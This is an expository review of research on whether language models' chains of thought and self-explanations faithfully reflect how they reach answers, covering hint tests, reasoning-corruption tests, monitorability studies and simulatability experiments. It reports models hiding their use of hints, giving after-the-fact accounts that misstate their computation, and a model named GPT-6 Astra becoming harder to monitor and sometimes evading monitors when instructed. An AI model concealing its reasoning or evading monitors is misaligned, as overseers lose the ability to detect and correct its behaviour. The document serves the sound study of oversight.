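This argument holds even when a system learns reasoning shortcuts. The reversed XOR network has perfect accuracy, but anybody who sees a picture of a 0 reported as "1" will spot the error. Leakage is harder to catch, because a "high debt" score of 0.92 looks right for an applicant with high debts. The advantage depends on the system showing its symbols and somebody checking them against the input, even when the answer is correct.

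A developer could therefore start by having people check a random sample of symbols or program lines against the inputs, then publishing the error rate. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports a manual check of every translated step in a system that reasons about computer code. Among other errors, the model sometimes left out conditions established earlier.

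An error rate measured by specialists doesn't show that an ordinary auditor would find the errors. To test this, the developer could plant mistranslations in some cases, give one group of auditors the programs and another group only a model's written reasoning, and compare how many errors each group finds in the same time. The claim that executing the stated steps makes a system auditable would fail if the group with the programs did no better, or if checking a translation took as long as solving the problem from scratch.

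## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

An executed program derives its answer from the lines that the user reads. A chain of thought is more loosely connected to the answer. Before a language model writes each word fragment, its network processes all the preceding text, so the question and the reasoning are both inputs to the answer. But the network can also get from the question to the answer through its hidden states, without using the written reasoning.

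The model gives answer a with probability p(a | q, r), where q is the question and r is the written reasoning. If this probability changes with r, the reasoning is part of the computation; otherwise it has no effect on the answer. Even when it is part of the computation, the reasoning can be an incomplete account, because the question may also affect the answer directly and something in the question may determine which reasoning the model writes.

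Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on two nearly identical loan applications, and its written reasoning may not show why. Each decision follows from the reasoning written for it, but if the sentence about religion changed what the model wrote, neither piece of reasoning includes the cause of the different decisions.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have contributed to that answer. It may still be accurate, but that isn't guaranteed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

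### Inserting a hint

The simplest test of written reasoning is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The religion experiment on loan applications worked much the same way.

Barez and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a pattern as the hint, ordering the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

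Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a hint that was much harder to overlook, an answer placed directly in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two studies, so the rate seems to depend on the choice of hints as well as on the model.

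METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, re-examined Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). The model acknowledged the hint 60 per cent of the time when it was a professor's opinion, and never when it was grading code that gave away the answer. METR found that these rates depended on details of how the hints were presented.

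METR also found that guessing can distort the results. Anthropic's original test counted a model as using a hint if it got a question wrong without the hint and right with it. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A hint test would have counted those 16 as uses of the hint, and the reasoning would have looked unfaithful for not mentioning a hint.

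A hint test doesn't detect influences that the researchers didn't plant. It also usually leaves out cases in which the answer stays the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and many of the models didn't mention the hint in those cases either. Omitting the hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness in these cases, because an explanation of the answer doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect on it.

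*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a model's reasoning unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention a hint. It argues that this usual reading of the tests assumes a network's computation can be written out as a neat sequence of steps, when any such text has to leave something out. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. How much an omission matters to an auditor depends on what the model left out. A summary of a loan decision can still be useful if it omits thousands of small influences, but not if it omits a forbidden one that reversed the decision.

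Hint tests also become less informative if newer models ignore the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, but argues that such tests are still mostly usable. A developer who reports how often a model mentioned the hints it used should also report how often it used them, since a mention rate of 50 per cent means very little if the model used the hints in only four cases.

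### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning, instead of the question, to see whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, most three to six sentences long.

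In the first test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with none, some or all of the reasoning, the answer was probably settled before the model wrote anything.

In another test, the researchers had a language model replace one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version, and the model under test continued from there. One question said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2 per cent, the product of the two figures. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

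The table covers four of the eight tasks. The scores in the last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, averaged over the points where they did so. Higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
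| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on the algebra problems but fewer than 10 per cent on the easy science questions. Answers can also depend on written reasoning that barely improves accuracy. This happened on the logic questions, where the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other task except algebra.

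Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. The same pattern appeared in addition problems, and reasoning also mattered less when the sums were easier. This is likely because a more capable model can work out an easy answer without writing anything down. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor, even on the same task.

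The other two tests looked for hidden ways the text might help. One checked whether reasoning helps only because the network does more calculation while writing it. The researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. The other checked whether the choice of words contains a code that a human reader would miss. The researchers had another model reword the reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. Both results concern one model from 2023, and the result for dots may depend on training. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved more problems with meaningless filler, particularly after suitable training.

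A step may have contributed to an answer even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a model might find √144 both by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 and by calculating. Deleting the recalled fact from the text would not change the answer, because the calculation still gives 12. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, since it may have changed only because the edited chain of thought is unlike anything the model would write. Tests that delete words from the input have the same problem.

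The loan case shows a bigger gap in this test, which can't detect what led the model to write its reasoning. If an auditor changed "the debt ratio is an insurmountable concern" to "the debt ratio is acceptable", the rejection might well become an approval, and the reasoning would pass because the answer depends on it. But the test starts from the finished text, so it would miss that a sentence about religion led the model to write "insurmountable". To find that out, the auditor has to change the application and let the model write new reasoning.

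*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller questions and found that corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corrupted steps with measurements of the hidden states to distinguish changes in the internal calculation from superficial changes in the output. It uses only problems that the model got right, which is standard in this field, but an auditor would also want to know about the wrong answers.

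### Comparing an explanation with hidden states

The tests described so far infer what happened inside the network from changes in its output. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) look inside the network instead. They study explanations that a model gives after its answer and have not yet applied the method to chains of thought.

In one example, researchers ask a model for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model answers "Sweden" and then explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. If the model took those two steps, its hidden states should have represented Bergman before it answered. The researchers use a second language model to extract the intermediate name from the explanation. They then use Patchscopes, a technique that turns hidden states into words, and count the explanation as faithful if the name appears in the words from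 any hidden state they examine.

When Google's Gemma 2 answered such questions correctly, its explanations were faithful 48.4 per cent of the time for the smallest version (2 billion parameters) and 68.8 per cent for the largest (27 billion). These figures exclude most of the questions, since even the largest version answered only 22.3 per cent correctly. The largest version's explanations named the correct intermediate person or thing in 77.8 per cent of its correct answers, but the researchers found it in the hidden states in only 64.9 per cent. In at least 12.9 per cent of its correct answers, the explanation therefore included a correct step that the researchers couldn't find in the hidden states. The model may have associated the film directly with Sweden and added Bergman afterwards, or Patchscopes may have failed to detect him.

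For tasks such as sorting news articles by subject, Bhan and colleagues gradually remove a concept that the explanation mentions, such as "business", from the model's hidden states and measure whether the probability of the answer changes. The faithfulness score is the share of mentioned concepts whose removal changes this probability. For correct answers on news articles, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 96 per cent and the larger Gemma 74 per cent. On legal documents they scored 56 and 53 per cent, while a smaller Mistral model scored 94.8 per cent. A developer can't infer from these results that larger models explain their answers more faithfully.

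The score can reveal invented reasons but not omitted ones, because the method tests only the concepts that an explanation mentions. If a loan model rejects an applicant because of both debt ratio and religion, but its explanation mentions only the debt ratio, the explanation still scores 100 per cent. A hint test checks for influences that the explanation leaves out. Using both methods would catch more faults, provided that the auditor has access to the model's hidden states.

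### The case against treating the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't count as an explanation without further verification. They set four requirements. Each step must be relevant, so that changing it could change the answer. The answer must result from the stated steps and not from some other factor. The text must state all the critical causes of the answer. The reasoning must be sound, for instance by following the rules of logic.

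Barez and colleagues require the text to identify the important causes and relate them correctly, not to describe every internal operation. Soundness fits awkwardly with their other requirements, because a faithful account of a bad argument would be unsound. They acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly required, although they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary.

In one example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It may miscalculate the third side as 16, then add 13 to the other two without comment and reach the correct answer of 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the correction must have come from computation that the text doesn't show. A careful reader can find this fault without access to the model, but couldn't tell from a coherent text that it had left out a shortcut.

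Barez and colleagues expect gaps between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer to persist because of how transformers, the networks behind current language models, are built. Transformers process many pieces of information in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, while a text presents one step after another. The written reasoning is therefore likely to omit parts of the process, but this doesn't establish how often the omissions matter. Barez and colleagues also note that much of the evidence comes from small models and may not carry over to larger ones with different training.

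They also tried to estimate how many researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention the technique and had GPT-4o classify their claims from excerpts. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the text being a faithful account of the model's computation. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots. The counts depend heavily on how the papers are classified. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 papers that treated the technique as a way to interpret models, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Both versions support the claim that the assumption is common, but they don't establish a precise rate.

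### The case for using it as evidence

METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asks whether an observer can tell from it that the model did something of interest, which requires less than a full explanation. A model that needs the scratchpad for a task should leave traces of the task there, even if it never describes its own reasoning accurately.

To test this, METR compiled 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, giving each model only problems it had failed in all ten attempts. METR then added one of 131 clues to the prompt. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. If the model now got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

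To measure how much each clue depended on written reasoning, METR gave the model only the clue and asked for an immediate answer. METR classified a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model answered correctly at most 1 per cent of the time. It also excluded clues that the model couldn't reliably solve with reasoning.

METR distinguished between two standards. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one only requires the text to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it cites a made-up dream instead of the clue, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the arithmetic.

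The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues, but by the relaxed standard they almost never failed when they needed written reasoning. METR examined 21,272 such responses and found only three that plausibly showed neither the steps nor the use of a clue. Much of the disagreement about faithfulness therefore depends on whether the text must include an idea's source or only show what the model did with the idea.

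METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue. o3 was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the responses that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even for clues simple enough for the model to understand without reasoning, the detection rate was about 99 per cent.

These rates are impressive, but they wouldn't be enough for every audit. If 10 of 10,000 responses involved a hidden shortcut, the judge would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 responses without one, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. The test may also have been unusually easy. METR had to instruct the models strongly to use the clues, which made some of the reasoning look odd, and the responses with and without clues came from different kinds of prompt.

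Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). METR notes that the DeepMind team studied reasoning that models were prompted to write in their visible output, whereas METR studied the separate reasoning that some models are trained to produce before they respond. Because the two studies agree, the result is less likely to be specific to one kind of text.

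The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using chains of thought for monitoring and accept that a difficult task may force a model to reason in the text. METR warns against taking the text at face value. For example, it says that a model reviewing a job application might take protected characteristics into account without leaving a trace in the text, because this requires no elaborate reasoning.

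That describes the lender's problem almost exactly. A model can apply a small preference connected with religion without a scratchpad, so METR's results for difficult clues don't apply. The high detection rate for simple clues isn't very reassuring either. Missing working probably helped the judge detect them, because a correct answer to a competition problem looks suspicious without it. But a high debt ratio is a good reason to reject a loan, so a judge who reads the text has no missing step to notice.

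The chain of thought is much more likely to help with a more complicated fault, such as a model planning over many steps to conceal a mistake. A developer who offers written reasoning as a way to audit a model should therefore name the faults it should reveal and test whether the model can commit them without writing anything down.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures how useful a model's chain of thought is for catching misbehaviour, a property it calls monitorability. Guan and colleagues set out the company's approach in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The tests establish what information a monitor needs to catch the model in various scenarios. Some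 scenarios let the model behave as it normally would, while others push it to avoid detection.

Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness, because a text that leaves out most of the computation can still score well as long as it reveals the misbehaviour. Testers also have to define misbehaviour in advance, so a high score doesn't mean that the text would reveal a fault they hadn't thought to include in the scenarios.

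OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that monitorability has decreased since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as calling the decrease substantial. The decrease appeared at most output lengths, so it isn't simply a result of Astra writing less. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

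OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is reassuring only if the monitor detects misbehaviour in Astra as well as it did in the predecessor. If the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, and the chain of thought has become less revealing, some of the decrease could be due to missed cases.

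A similar problem affects another measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which detects reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. On 9 September, OpenAI revised that part to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would appear to improve even if its behaviour stayed the same.

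OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code within ordinary-looking text. The company infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's results. But which tasks need written reasoning depends on how much a network can work out before it writes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,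 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

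## Do a system's explanations help an observer predict its outputs?

Reading a chain of thought may help an observer predict the model's output on the next case, even if the text doesn't match what happened inside the network. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability.

In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, the observer looks for a change to the input that would alter the output. In more recent experiments, the researchers supply the changed input and the observer predicts the new output. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and its explanation is that debt payments of 42 per cent of income are too high. The observer receives a copy of the application with the payments changed to 25 per cent, and predicts an approval. The researchers run the model on the copy to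 check the prediction.

### Predicting twice

An observer who knows how lenders think could predict a loan decision without the explanation, so a correct prediction alone is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Researchers therefore ask for one prediction without the explanation and one with it, and count only the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) takes this two-phase design from earlier work that includes *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020). *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations written by language models, but measured accuracy only when observers had the explanations. The 2026 studies compare accuracy with and without them.

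Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also adjust for how much room the observer had to improve. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalized gain is 9 / 30, or 30 per cent. A normalized gain of 100 per cent means that the observer predicted every output correctly with the explanations, and a negative one means that the explanations made the predictions less accurate. The measure becomes unreliable when the observer is nearly always right without explanations. If the observer starts at 98 per cent accuracy, one more correct prediction in every hundred raises the normalized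 gain by 50 points.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked each model to choose between two answers and explain its choice. Six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Five language models, including four of the 18, acted as observers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs.

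On average, the explanations helped observers predict the outputs of all 18 models. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the smallest normalized gain, 11.0 per cent, as its explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 65.7 to 69.5 per cent. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had the largest, 36.5 per cent. The gains were 34.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 28.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the strongest models didn't give the most useful explanations.

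A model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict, however well it explains itself. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models many times and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer. This observer would score 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the real observers scored about 35 per cent for both. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the gap between the real observers' scores and 100 per cent.

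In 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the model's choice wrongly even though they had the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading", but that is too strong for some of the cases they counted, because the observers would have been wrong in those cases without the explanation too.

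### Explanations that supply facts

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's output without revealing anything about how the model decides. In forward simulation, it can do this just by restating the answer. An observer who reads "this application should be rejected because the debts are high" can predict the rejection. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem "leakage", meaning that the explanation gives away the answer, not that a concept variable carries hidden information. Counterfactual simulation largely avoids the problem because the observer sees the original answer in both phases.

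The explanation may still contain facts that answer the new question. This probably affected the results of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), which compares different kinds of explanations. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

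Some of the explanations were feature attributions from MExGen, a program that altered parts of the passage, measured how the model's output changed, and ranked sentences and words by their influence. A fixed template then presented the top-ranked sentence as the one the model mainly relied on. The models wrote the other explanations themselves, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a justification after it. The table shows the lowest and highest gains across the three models in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, in percentage points.

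| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in full | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than fluent wording. But that information may be about the passage rather than the model. They say the observer is given the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation. An observer without the passage would benefit from any sentence quoted from it.

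One example shows how this could work. The quoted sentence says that Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine, while the reworded version mentions only the engine and its patent. If the next question were when Woolf invented the method, only the quoted sentence would supply the answer. In another example, a chain of thought helped the observer because it stated that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", the subject of the next question.

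For Llama 3, a randomly chosen sentence, used as a control, raised exact matches by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence that MExGen ranked highest. This shows that the choice of sentence matters, but not that the observer learned how Llama 3 decides. The dataset includes questions written to resemble one another, so the sentence that answers one question is more likely than a random sentence to be relevant to the next. The result also depends on the observer. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the top-ranked sentence added only 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still added 17.9.

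Chains of thought don't have the advantage on every task either. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for users helped observers more than chains of thought did. The chains averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, so the relevant reasons may have been harder to find. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the chains of thought averaged about 30 to 36 words.

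### Observers who already know the task

Explanations help an observer less when it can already predict the system well. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B predicted correctly 65.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 76.9 per cent with them. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Its normalized gain was also smaller, at about 23 per cent compared with 34 per cent for Qwen. A developer could therefore make the same explanations look more helpful by choosing a weaker observer.

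Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a changed input to produce a changed output. Without explanations, the observer Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 20.4 per cent. Confident wording about the original answer could by itself produce some of this improvement.

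In their January study, Hong and Roth used both people and language models as observers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and collected explanations of the answers. With these explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy as an observer rose by about 31 points on average, and the stronger GPT-4.1's rose by about 15.

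The human results were much weaker. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with the explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is dangerous for an auditor.

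The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so unevenly. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. But one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this case as an example of how a persuasive detail can distract someone who would otherwise have predicted correctly.

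The large gap between people and language models is partly a result of the scoring. The volunteers had to choose yes or no, but the language models could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one comparison, where GPT-4 wrote both the chains of thought and the follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6 per cent without the explanations to 80.7 per cent with them. But the share of questions on which it made a prediction also rose, from 56.6 to 91.4 per cent, and its accuracy when it did predict rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. If it had guessed yes or no at random whenever it declined, its accuracy would have been about 69 per cent without the explanations and 85 per cent with them, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

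(A few of the published figures can't be right, because they give more correct predictions than predictions. The figures in this comparison are consistent with one another.)

Language models are poor substitutes for human observers here, although they can make thousands of predictions for little money. On the questions that both answered, the language model's yes-or-no prediction matched the human one only about 60 per cent of the time.

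### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3, that had given the same answer. If observers predicted just as accurately with the replacement, the original explanation gave them no information specific to the model that wrote it.

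The models' own explanations helped slightly more than those written by a different model. Depending on the model family, normalized gains were between 30.2 and 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and between 28.0 and 33.2 per cent with the borrowed ones. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 percentage points, and largest for GPT-5, at 4.3. Borrowed explanations therefore provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit of the models' own.

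Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information that a model has about itself and outsiders lack. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

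A model's explanations can help an observer predict its outputs even if the model doesn't inspect its own workings. If a model has learned that new employees tend to leave, it may apply that belief when it makes a decision and repeat it when it explains the decision. The observer then learns something true about the model, even though the model hasn't observed its own calculation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no self-knowledge in a stricter test than Mayne and colleagues used. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the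 outside model had seen only that the two models agreed on one answer, so it had much less chance to learn how the other behaved.

The disagreement is unresolved. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues, using planted hints, did find privileged self-knowledge in the same pair of models. Karvonen's group suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more training to show it across such varied behaviour.

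In a similar exchange in the June study by Hong and Roth, Llama 3's chains of thought raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3, as one would expect if much of it came from facts about the passage.

### Choosing what to change

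The size of the change to the inputs can determine the result of the test. If the change is too small, the observer can predict correctly by repeating the original answer. If it is too large, the new question tests something the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the weight of the pea, but the observer also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

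Inputs that researchers or language models invent can also be unrealistic, such as a patient record with a medically impossible combination of findings. Mayne and colleagues instead chose pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. When they allowed the pairs used to test Qwen 3 32B to differ more, the normalized gain fell steadily, as one would expect if an explanation applies mainly to similar cases.

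Hong and Roth compared seven ways of writing follow-up questions. The volunteers' accuracy rose most, by 6 points, when background facts were added to the question. It fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5 and didn't change on those written by Llama 3.3. With only 100 predictions of each type, these differences are too small to rank the methods, but a developer could easily choose a method that gives a favourable result.

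Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour that was hard to explain. They collected tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses. Claude then proposed causes and tested each one by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the highest possible number is 11. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had led to the mistake.

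The observer reads the original conversation and predicts whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as having no effect if the difference was at most 15 points. The edits with no effect were hard to rule out in advance, because Claude had thought each one promising enough to try.

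Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3.5 397B, why they had behaved as they did, and gave the explanations to five observers ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers predicted the models' behavior no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained both models to give explanations based on the results of experiments on why they behaved as they did. Claude ran the experiments on the smaller model, and the larger model ran them on itself. The new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific causes that were often wrong.

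Reading the models' hidden states didn't help either. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe hidden states in words or as lists of named features. Its probability of rating a random true claim about Gemma 3 27B above a random false one was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of them. With one of the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability fell from 0.793 to 0.654. That tool often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

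### Why the results disagree

Mayne and colleagues found clear gains from explanations that models write without special training, but Karvonen and colleagues found none. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because both teams tested Qwen 3 8B, which had a normalized gain of 29.2 per cent in Mayne and colleagues' study. Karvonen and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, but Mayne and colleagues also found gains for models that don't write reasoning first. Observer strength doesn't explain it either, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weakest observers in Karvonen and colleagues' study.

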